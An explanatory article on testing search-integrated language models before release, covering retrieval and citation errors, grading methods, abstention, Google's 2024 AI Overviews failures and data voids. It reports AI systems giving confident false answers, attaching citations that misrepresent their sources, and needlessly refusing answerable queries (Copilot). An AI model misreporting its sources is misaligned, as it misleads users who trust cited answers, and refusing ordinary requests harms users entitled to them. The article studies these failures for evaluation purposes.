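# Testing search-integrated language models before release: adversarial and rare queries

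## How search-integrated language models work and how they are tested before release

A search-integrated language model answers a question by searching the web and writing a response from the pages it finds. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary links on a results page. Google's AI Mode, ChatGPT's search feature and Perplexity do much the same in a conversation. In May 2026, Google's chief executive reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). Many of these people never chose to consult a language model. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn the overviews off, though they can pick a links-only filter after each search.

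Companies that build search-integrated language models test them for factual accuracy and safety before release. But users ask things that no tester thought of, and many of those queries are rare. Some people also write adversarial queries, which are meant to make the system give false or harmful answers, and some publish web pages with the same aim.

### From query to answer

The software first has to determine whether to show an AI answer. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only if it adds something to the ordinary results and Google's systems have high confidence in its quality. Google also tries to avoid showing overviews on highly sensitive topics and may not show them for breaking news. Its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, adds that overviews "often don't trigger".

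How often Google shows an AI Overview depends heavily on how people phrase their queries. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Half of the sample was about sport, so 13.7% is a poor estimate of the rate across all Google traffic, but the gap between questions and keywords is too large for the choice of sample to explain.

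A system can err either way when it decides whether to show an answer. Withholding a good answer does little harm, since the user still has the links. Showing an answer when the web offered no sound basis for one is worse. There is some evidence that Google's filter catches bad answers. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined queries about baby care and pregnancy and found overviews that Google had generated and then suppressed. Some of the results pages also had a featured snippet, an older feature that highlights an answer from a web page. On those pages, only 31% of the suppressed overviews agreed with the snippet, compared with 67% of the visible ones, although disagreement alone doesn't show which of the two was wrong. Tests of the text generator without the filter will therefore count errors that no user would have seen.

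In a chatbot, the corresponding decision is whether to search at all. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) tested this decision in several systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o with search as an optional tool. GPT-4o correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without running any searches. But when asked for the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton, who had just died, it answered that he was alive.

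Once a search is under way, the system usually rewrites the query. In what Google calls "query fan-out", a model generates several related searches and runs them together. Google's current guide for website owners gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. If the system misinterprets the question when rewriting it, every later step works on the wrong question. AI Overviews made a single mistake in the capital-cities test, when it confused the country of Georgia with the US state and gave Atlanta as the capital. Outsiders can't tell whether that error came from the rewriting or a later step.

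Even small edits that preserve a query's meaning can change the sources behind an AI Overview. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources before and after such edits using rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for ranked lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists and gives the most weight to the top places. The overlap was 0.49, about 29% lower than between two runs of the same unedited query.

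The searches then go to Google's index and core ranking systems, which pick the pages the model will read. Writing from retrieved pages is called retrieval-augmented generation. Overviews often draw on the links directly below them, but Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that overviews cited appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same query. The cited sites scored higher on credibility than the first page as a whole and slightly lower than its top three links. Retrieval can introduce errors by supplying a page that is out of date, a joke, or planted to mislead. Where the web has little reliable content on a subject (a "data void"), even a flawless ranking system can return unreliable pages.

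The model composes its answer from these pages and can misread them. Xu and colleagues used another language model to break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 atomic claims (single checkable statements) and compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims. For example, one overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The cited pages conflicted with each other on another 1.4% of the claims, such as the release year of a film. The largest group of failures, 7.0% of all claims, was of claims that appeared on none of the cited pages the researchers could retrieve.

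That last group shows that when the system attaches citations, it can link a claim to a page that doesn't contain it. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site, but no cited page mentioned AXS. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the cited pages. The combined figure of 11% may be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If all those pages had backed the claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some of the remaining unsupported claims are weather readings that had changed by the time of the check.

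### Why testing the language model alone is not enough

Developers commonly test a language model by running each question once through its API, the interface other programs use to call it, and reporting accuracy. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, checked how well this practice predicts what ChatGPT users get. They put 401 questions from two existing tests, one on social bias and one on safety, to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the public chat page. On each, they ran every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, producing 4,812 answers in total.

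Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. With search off, the chat page did worse than the API on both tests; with search on, it did better on one of them. Up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers across the three runs, and questions that ChatGPT refused in one setting often got answers in another. The tests used multiple-choice questions about bias and safety, which people rarely look up, so the 8-point drop doesn't estimate how search affects factual accuracy. Search clearly helps with a question about a boxer's death, for example. On other questions too, a score measures the whole combination of model, search, hidden instructions and moderation.

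Web pages change every day, and Google can adjust its ranking without changing the language model. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the two rounds of AI Overviews had only 18% of their linked pages in common, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. The answers still covered much the same topics.

Much of the variation appears even when a prompt is repeated on the same day. For *Don't Measure Once* (2026), researchers sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google AI Mode several times within a day in March 2026. They compared the lists of sources by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The averages were between 0.32 and 0.43. Two lists of seven sources with four in common would score 0.4.

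Different sources sometimes produce a different answer. Kirsten and colleagues also collected questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed verdict, and asked them again after five minutes. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews correctly answered no, but five minutes later it answered yes. A tester who asked only once would have recorded a pass. In two rounds of this experiment, 17% and 11% of the verdicts from AI Overviews changed within five minutes. For Sonar, a search model made by Perplexity, the figure was 27%.

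*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, describes a generated search answer as "one draw from a distribution". If the answer to some query is wrong one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and one who runs the query three times independently still has a 73% chance (0.9³). The researchers also found that some parts of Reddit gave much less stable results than others, and they warn that an audit of large, popular communities could make a system look more stable than it is. If this holds for the web at large, tests built from common questions will overstate both the system's accuracy and its consistency.

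### The main kinds of test

Developers rely mainly on four methods. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It lets anyone compare two systems, or two versions of one system, on equal terms. But the questions stay the same as the web changes, and the people who write them are seldom users of the product.

Testers can instead sample typical queries from logs of what people have asked, run them through the new system and have people or other models grade the answers. Google has long used human quality raters and side-by-side comparisons to evaluate its search results. Because such a sample fairly represents ordinary use, it contains few examples of any particular kind of unusual query.

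In red-teaming, people or software deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. This can uncover faults that no sample of reasonable size would contain, but it cannot be used to estimate how often users will encounter them.

The remaining method is a trial on a small share of live traffic. The company turns the feature on for some users, or for volunteers, and monitors the results. This tests the feature on real queries, but any wrong answers reach real people. Google ran AI Overviews in Search Labs, its opt-in program for experiments, before the general release, and began testing AI Mode there in March 2025.

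### The launch of AI Overviews in May 2024

Google had done most of this by May 2024, and the launch still went badly. The company announced at its developer conference that month that it would bring AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including recommendations to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza and to put gasoline in spaghetti. *Google's AI search setback*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, collected several such answers. Its writer confirmed firsthand one of the most famous, which recommended eating one to three rocks a day and came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

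Later that month, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on Google's blog that the company had tested the feature extensively, with red-teaming, samples of typical user queries and trials on a proportion of search traffic. She said its accuracy in those tests was on par with that of featured snippets, but gave no number for either. The tests did not have millions of people typing new searches, some of them nonsensical and seemingly aimed at producing errors.

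Reid also pointed to a very large number of faked screenshots. Some implied that Google had given dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, or depression, but Google said those overviews never appeared. Other errors were real, but because of the fakes, nobody can estimate an error rate by counting social media posts.

Reid attributed the real errors to three causes. The system had misinterpreted the query, it had misinterpreted a nuance of language on a web page, or the web had little good information on the subject. Her main example was the query "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically nobody had asked Google that question before the screenshots spread, and hardly any web page treats it seriously. A satirical article had addressed it, and a maker of geological software had republished the article on its website. The overview summarized that page and linked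 to it.

In this case, retrieval found one of the few pages on the subject, the model reported what the page said, and the citation linked to it. But no step identified the page as a joke or stopped the overview from appearing. A grader who checked only whether the cited page supported the answer would have passed it. The glue answer arose similarly, from what Reid called sarcastic or "troll-y" content in discussion forums. She said the system had misread the language of a page in only a small number of cases.

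Google's fixes fit this diagnosis. The company made more than a dozen technical changes, and Reid described some of them. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should get no overview, and limited the use of satire and humor. It cut back on user-generated content in answers where it could mislead. It restricted overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful, and refined the conditions for showing them on health topics. All the changes Reid described concern which pages the system uses or whether the user sees an overview, rather than the language model itself.

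Reid also reports in the post that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an overview. This figure covers content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, but it is easily misread as a rate of factual error. An overview can get the capital of Georgia wrong without violating any policy. Reid does not say whether the answers about rocks and glue counted as violations. The figure also counts each distinct query once, even if a million people typed it, and includes only the violations that Google found.

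Google argued that the failures were rare. A spokesperson, Meghann Farnsworth, told *The Verge* that they came from "generally very uncommon queries". Platformer agreed that asking about gasoline in spaghetti was uncommon, but disagreed about the other queries. People often ask about American presidents, and an overview had stated that only 17 of them were white and that one was Muslim. People also commonly ask how to get cheese to stick to pizza, and Google's older search had handled both topics without trouble. Platformer added that Google could have started with a few narrow categories.

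Platformer has the stronger argument about the ordinary queries. Reid gave evidence of rarity only for the rocks question, pointing readers to Google Trends, the company's public record of search interest. Part of the dispute is about what to count, since a particular wording can be rare while its subject is common. But if the subject was common, samples of typical queries should have included something similar, so either the samples were too small or the graders let bad answers through. Either would be a fault in the testing, which a surge of strange new searches isn't needed to explain.

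Platformer reported within days that the rocks answer was gone, and a current model may well recognize satire that the 2024 system treated as fact. Google Search has also changed. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October data from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. Google had already combined AI Mode and AI Overviews into one search experience by July, as Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. When Google introduced AI Mode, it expected the new mode to give AI answers to far more queries than AI Overviews did. Several of the 2024 fixes worked by showing no answer, and a product designed to answer nearly everything can use that fix less often.

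## What counts as a correct answer: truth, support by sources, and declining to answer

The AI Overview that recommended eating rocks matched the page it cited and was still wrong. A tester therefore has to define "correct" before counting errors. For a search-integrated language model, the word covers four properties. An answer is true if it agrees with the facts. It has support if a cited page contains what the answer claims. Its citations are accurate if the link attached to each claim leads to the page that backs it, rather than to a dead address or an unrelated article. Finally, the system should abstain, by declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known, if the question has no answer or the search has turned up no sound basis for one.

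### How the properties come apart

An out-of-date page, like satire, can support a false answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as August 8, 2026. The model ran one search, got 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

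Checking the cited page catches most out-of-date answers. Walters and colleagues examined 33 citations that models had attached to such answers, and in 27 cases the cited page contradicted the answer. The same was true of only 6 of the 694 citations attached to up-to-date answers.

The opposite case is a true answer with no support, which happens when a model relies on what it learned in training. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health queries, found that OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini ran a search for only 50.3% of 380 requests. It answered the rest without citations, in responses averaging over 1,300 characters. Many of these answers may be true, but they give readers no sources to check them against.

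An unsupported answer can also be right by luck. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested this with problems that each lacked one piece of information. The researchers prepared two versions of every problem that looked identical to the model, but the missing value made the model's answer right in one and wrong in the other. In an experiment with 64 cases, 21 answers lacked the necessary evidence, and 11 of those were right by luck. When a control program then made the model fetch the evidence, the 10 wrong answers became right and the other 11 stayed right. The near-even split results from the design, so it is little evidence of how often unsupported answers are right in ordinary use.

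Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied ordinary use by analyzing conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also put 1,000 of the users' prompts to models through the companies' APIs. They split the answers into claims and looked for support in the citation right after each claim, the other citations in the answer, and pages that the search had returned but the answer never cited. The citation right after the claim was the most common source of support, at 30–46% depending on the platform and setting. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims had support only in uncited pages. Upwards of 15–20% had no support in any of these sources.

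A model then rated how factual the claims were on a scale up to 5. For ChatGPT, claims backed by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, claims backed only by an uncited page averaged 3.33, and claims with no support averaged 2.84. Supported claims therefore seem more likely to be true, while the placement of the citation mostly affects whether a reader can check the claim.

### Grading a long answer

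A long answer usually contains both correct and incorrect claims, so graders split it into atomic claims, check each one and add up the results.

Xu and colleagues published the instructions they gave a language model for grading AI Overviews, along with a worked example about the 2026 NFL Draft, at which American football teams pick new players. The overview's opening sentence gave the dates, the city and the two venues. The model split this into two claims, one for the dates and city and one for the venues, and wrote "2026 NFL Draft" in both so that each made sense alone. The instructions also excluded advice, opinions, headings and duplicates. The overview, only a few lines long, yielded 13 claims.

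The model then received the numbered claims with the full text of the pages the overview cited, and gave each claim one of five labels. Three labels cover the kinds of unsupported claim already described, which together make up 11.0% of claims. The model labeled another 84.6% "clear" and 4.4% "vague", which means the pages support the claim only in broader or less direct terms. One "vague" claim was that the 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. The only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony, though another gave the show's usual length. A stricter grader could fail that claim, and failing all the "vague" ones would raise the unsupported share from 11.0% to 15.4%.

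The model compared every claim with all the cited pages, so this procedure measures support but is a weak test of citation accuracy. A claim passes even if the link beside it is wrong, as long as another link in the same overview supports it. To check citation accuracy, a tester has to compare each claim with its own link.

Measuring truth requires evidence from outside the answer's citations. The grader can run an independent search, which works for almost any claim, but it relies on the same web the system used. If that web is full of satire or old pages, the grader can make the same mistake as the system. Walters and colleagues avoided this by starting from 225 facts that had recently changed, such as a footballer's club or a line on a drug label, and taking most of the current values from Wikipedia, Wikidata and government records. This standard is firmer, but it only works for questions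 whose answers are recorded in a reliable source.

### From claims to whole answers

The last step is to combine the verdicts, and the result depends heavily on the method. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a chart of factual errors on prompts from real ChatGPT use, with browsing on. GPT-5-thinking is the version that reasons at length before it answers, and o3 and GPT-4o are older models.

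| Model | Incorrect claims | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The figures for independent errors are calculated from OpenAI's chart. If 95.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims are correct and an average answer has 7.2 correct claims, that answer has about 7.5 claims in all (7.2 ÷ 0.955). If each claim were right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.955 to the power of 7.5, or about 71%, so about 29% of answers would contain at least one error.

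That is six times the 4.8% in the chart. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI counted only answers with at least one major error, so a slightly wrong date would add to the 4.5% of incorrect claims but not to the 4.8% of answers. The gap also arises because errors cluster. If a model misreads the question or relies on a bad page, several claims in the same answer go wrong, which leaves more of the other answers free of errors.

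The chart doesn't show how much each of these contributes. Answers contain 7.5 claims on average, and 4.5% of claims are wrong, which works out to about 0.34 errors per answer. The share of answers with at least one error could be anywhere from 4.8%, the share with a major error, to 34%, the share if no answer had more than one error.

Xu and colleagues' data do show failures clustering within overviews, but these failures are unsupported claims rather than false ones. Their overviews averaged 13 claims, and 89% of the claims had support. If claims failed independently, about 22% of 13-claim overviews would be fully supported, but 41.9% of all overviews were. Short overviews explain some of the difference because they have fewer claims that could fail. However, 205 of the 7,491 overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims, which would almost never happen by chance in an overview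 of 13 claims. Some of these clusters come from the outdated weather readings mentioned earlier, which helped lower the climate category's pass rate to 48%.

A developer can thus describe the same model as wrong in 4.5% of its claims or in up to a third of its answers. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. From o3 to GPT-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by a factor of 2.8, and the share of answers with a major error fell by a factor of 4.6. Requiring answers to be supported as well as true can lower a score much further. The AI company Oumi found that 91% of the AI Overviews it tested on benchmark questions were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

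### How graders err

A grader can miss part of an answer before it checks anything. Two people compared 100 overviews with the claims that Xu and colleagues' model had extracted from them. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but 273 facts were missing, or about 17% of the total. In the NFL example, the overview listed ESPN among the broadcasters, but none of the 13 claims covers that. Nobody checks the missing facts, so the published error rate is right only if they are about as reliable as the others.

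People also rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The model was too lenient in the other two. But 20 verdicts per label is a small sample when one label covers 82,933 claims. If even 5% of the claims that passed had no support, the unsupported share would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%.

Graders also differ in how strict they are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) had three language models check answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written from online videos. GPT-5.2 reported many more errors than the other two, mainly because it more readily failed claims that were broadly right but overstated what the video showed. People reviewed 49 of the flagged claims and found at most two false alarms for GPT-5.2, so its strictness looks justified. But because the review covered only flagged claims, it could not show how many errors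 all three models had missed.

Human graders are still needed even when several models grade the answers. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that three model graders agreed with each other on 89.4% of verdicts about accuracy and 92.3% about abstention. Agreement with human graders was lower, at 84%. Models can all apply the same wrong standard for a good answer, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

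Truth seems harder to grade than support. In Amani and colleagues' study, people agreed with 93% of the model's judgments on whether a page supported a claim. On the quality ratings, which included factuality, people's scores were within one point of the model's only 67–77% of the time. That is weak agreement on such a short scale, and a reason to be cautious about the gap between 3.47 and 2.84. A grader can judge support by comparing two texts but needs to know the subject to judge truth, which may be why so many studies of AI search measure support instead.

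Restricting what a grading model may decide can limit grading errors. Walters and colleagues let a language model pass a citation only if it could quote the supporting words from a saved copy of the page, and they never let it fail one. People made or confirmed every unfavorable verdict that needed judgment. This division of work kept the human grading manageable across more than 30,000 replies. Saving the pages also avoids the problem of content that changes, such as weather forecasts.

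### What tests of citations have found

In an early test in February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined eight AI search tools. Columbia Journalism Review published the results the next month as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave each tool an excerpt from every article, making 1,600 queries. They asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts that brought up the original article in the top three results of an ordinary Google search.

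The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Sometimes a tool identified the right article but linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL. Such a copy can fully support the answer, but it is not the page the researchers asked for.

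These numbers don't measure performance in everyday use, since few people paste in an excerpt and ask where it came from. The researchers also ran each query only once and noted that a repeat would probably give different outputs. But the task was easy for an ordinary search engine, so obscure material doesn't explain the failures.

Invented links now appear much rarer, although later studies used different tasks and so can't be compared directly. Amani and colleagues found that 1–2% of cited addresses were made up. Models also cite pages that no longer exist. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations were unreachable, depending on the model. In one case, a model cited the official US climate assessment at a government address that had gone offline months earlier.

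Seo and colleagues also ran one of the largest tests of whether cited pages support the answers that cite them. They put 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models from five companies. They collected the cited pages and could check 761,495 citations. In 30.6% of these, the sentence in the answer misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. Claude Sonnet got only 13.1% of its citations wrong, but because it gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers had at least one bad citation.

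The 30.6% is nearly three times the failure rate that Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews. Some of the difference comes from the method, because Seo and colleagues compared each sentence with the one page it cited and gave no credit if another citation backed it. Their questions were also harder, covering subjects such as medicine, law and finance, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches. The grading is also less certain because it relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, though its verdicts matched people's fairly well in samples of 200. Seo and colleagues call their rates conservative because they could not collect many forum pages. That is plausible for their findings on poor sources, but a page collected only in part would make a sound claim look invented.

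Walters and colleagues report far better results. With live web search, GPT-5.6 Luna was right on 93.5% of the open questions it answered, and a citation contradicted the answer in 2.6% of graded replies. However, the facts they tested were short and had a single current value. They also counted only contradictions, not claims that the cited page failed to mention. Contradictions made up a similar share of claims, 2.7%, in Xu and colleagues' study. The lower rate therefore can't be credited to the newer model alone.

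Their study also suggests a reason for many of the errors. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 53.6% of the time from the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page. In a controlled comparison of seven model setups, answers based only on extracts had a citation that contradicted them 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than others, so the comparison does not prove that skipping the page caused the errors. In a separate trial on 50 sports claims, though, putting the right page in the prompt cut one model's errors from 14 to none.

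A citation can also be faithful to a poor source. Seo and colleagues judged 27.1% of citations to come from an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations came from unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented their source. For Claude Haiku, 30.1% came from unsuitable sources and 12.3% misrepresented them. When the researchers asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported it faithfully, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of their citations failed the check.

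Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of an overview's sources had little to do with how well those sources supported its claims. Restricting a system to reputable websites would therefore not stop it from misreporting them, so testers have to check which sources it chooses separately from how accurately it reports them.

### Questions that should not get an answer

All the rates so far concern answers that a system gave. To judge abstention, a tester has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose one system gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and declines the other 30, while another gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second system gets more questions right, but the first is right 86% of the time when it answers. Walters and colleagues' 93.5% leaves out refusals, so it indicates how far to trust an answer but not how often a user will get one.

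The Tow Center test showed the same trade-off in real products. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than their free counterparts, because they declined less often. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and never declined. Microsoft's Copilot declined more queries than it answered. None of the publishers had blocked Copilot's access, and every excerpt was easy to find, so many of those refusals were probably failures too.

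A fair test of abstention needs both answerable and unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues built one called OverSearchQA, with 1,188 queries split evenly between the two kinds and matched for length and subject. Some of the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Any response that withheld a direct answer counted as abstaining, including one that pointed out the problem with the question.

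The researchers ran nine models with and without a search tool, which in the main experiment covered only Wikipedia. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. On questions with false premises, that rate fell from 69.6% to 60.7%.

The averages overstate the effect for most of the models. The paper's scores for the nine models average 53.6% before search, not 54.7%, and much of the drop comes from Hermes3-3B, a very small model that fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% before search and 50.2% after, and one improved slightly. But live web search, which is closer to how the products work, did more harm than Wikipedia. Six of the models were also tested with it, and all six got worse, with average abstention falling from 52.5% without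 search to 46.5%. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the levels may well have changed since.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the cause is that web pages mostly record what is known and seldom mention that a question has no answer. Of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, only 13–22% gave any sign that the question could not be answered. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the evidence gave such a sign, but only 16–20% of the time when all of it seemed to support some answer, though the questions in these groups may have differed in difficulty. Adding artificial documents that warned of the problem with a question improved abstention by just 3.6 points, perhaps because the search seldom ranked them highly.

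As the researchers raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19, its accuracy leveled off after about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. GPT-4o-mini became more likely to answer an unanswerable question after a run of ordinary ones. A test made of single, unconnected questions would miss this effect.

The wording of the instructions had a larger effect. Telling six models that declining was acceptable raised their average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions only from 71.4% to 69.9%. Giving them examples of good refusals raised abstention to 63.4%. Such instructions can improve a product, but they can also distort a test. Walters and colleagues ended most of their prompts with a required answer line that included "cannot verify" as an option, and found that the line cut GPT-5.6 Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage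 points. Ordinary users don't add such a line, so they will probably get false answers more often than testers who do.

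## Rare queries and thinly covered subjects

Ordinary users also ask about a far wider range of things than testers do. A few queries come up constantly, but a very large number come up only once or twice. These rare queries, known as the "long tail", together make up a large share of use.

*Head-to-Tail* (2023), a test of what language models know about popular and obscure subjects, divides subjects by popularity into a "head", "torso" and "tail". Its example uses twelve imaginary subjects whose popularity scores add up to 24. The head is one subject that scores 8, the torso is three that score 4, 2 and 2, and the tail is eight that score 1 each, so each group has a third of the total. If the scores represent search traffic, a tester can cover two-thirds of it with four subjects but needs another eight to cover the rest. On a real search engine, the tail contains far too many subjects for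 any test to cover.

About 15% of the searches Google sees each day are completely new, and this has been true for more than a decade, according to *How well do you know Google Search?*, an interview on the company's marketing site, Think with Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022) reports that the share was 25% in 2007. John Mueller of Google expected language models to raise the share, but told an audience in New York that it is still around 15%, according to notes in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*.

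Think with Google also puts the total at more than five trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day. If 15% of those are new, that is about 2 billion new searches a day. But it is unclear from these statements whether a new typo counts as a new search, or whether the 15% is a share of all searches or only of distinct ones, so the number of new questions could be much smaller.

AI search probably has a longer tail of rare queries than ordinary search, because its queries are longer and can vary in more ways. The average query in AI Mode is three times as long as a traditional one, according to Google data reported by PPC Land (2026). Mohan (2026), in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*, wrote that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch.

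### Five ways for a query to be rare

A rare query can be an unusual wording of a common question. It can be about an obscure subject, such as Pope John XIX. It can combine conditions that are each common but seldom occur together, such as a dinner recipe that suits three allergies. It can come from a language or place with few users. Or it can fall into a data void, where the web has little reliable content.

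Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, applied it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The researcher danah boyd later recalled, in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, that they had noticed people building web content around novel terms to attract curious people, and that the name referred to the lack of other content to find.

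One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing reported tens of thousands of results for it, but most of the first page came from services that automatically produce a page for every town in the country. Almost nobody searched for the place, so people had little reason to write anything better.

Most data voids are on rarely searched subjects, but not all. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small place in Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Many then did, while reliable reports were still scarce. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) added outdated terms, which people keep searching for long after writers have stopped using them. The 2018 paper also counted an image search for "CEO" as a data void, because it returned mostly white men. That stretches the definition, since the web has plenty of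 pictures of executives, but it shows that biased results can come from a very common query.

The two most famous AI Overviews of 2024 show why a tester has to distinguish these kinds of rarity. How to keep cheese on a pizza is a common question with plenty of sound advice online, so better ranking could have kept out the forum joke about glue. The question about eating rocks was rare and fell in a data void, where better ranking could have done little. John XIX is a third case, an obscure subject with a good Wikipedia article.

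Nobody has a good estimate of how many searches fall into data voids. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) measured the share in an unusual sample of 1.4 million queries, taken from social media posts that urged people to search for something. They ran every query in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. For part of that time, Google placed a warning banner above results when its systems lacked confidence in the results' overall quality. The banner appeared for 0.021% of the queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third, although the quality of the results had barely changed.

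The researchers then trained a model to recognize the kinds of queries and results that had received the banner. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. At those rates, a random sample of 1,000 queries would contain about 4 to 12 data voids. The share for everyday searches is probably lower, because the sampled queries came from posts that tell people what to search for, and such posts often lead to poor results. Robertson and colleagues also note that their sample was mostly English and that other languages may have more data voids, so the estimate could instead be too low.

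Google's detection was also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the flagged queries about every four hours, an average of 3.2% of those with a banner lost it by the next search, and changes in the results could not fully explain why. A system that withholds AI answers when the sources are weak has to make a similar judgment and may be just as inconsistent.

### A reworded health query and a chatbot's surname

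*Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, the Guardian, January 2026) reported that Google had removed some AI Overviews after the newspaper found false and misleading health information in them. One overview gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so people with worrying results could have mistaken them for healthy ones.

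Google stopped showing overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and for the same question about liver function tests. But Storyboard18 reports that the Guardian still got overviews for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range". Checks several hours after publication found no overview for any variant, though Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. A spokesperson said that Google doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when overviews lack context, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

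Google may have been partway through a broader change when the Guardian checked, or it may have removed the variants because of the article. Either way, the first removal fixed only part of the fault. After the 2024 launch, Google had written that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but makes updates that help broad sets of queries, including ones it has yet to see. The liver case suggests that testers should check for themselves whether a fix extends beyond the original query. Many reliable pages cover liver tests, so "lft reference range" was rare only in its wording. A tester who rechecked only the original query would have recorded the fault as fixed when some users could still encounter it.

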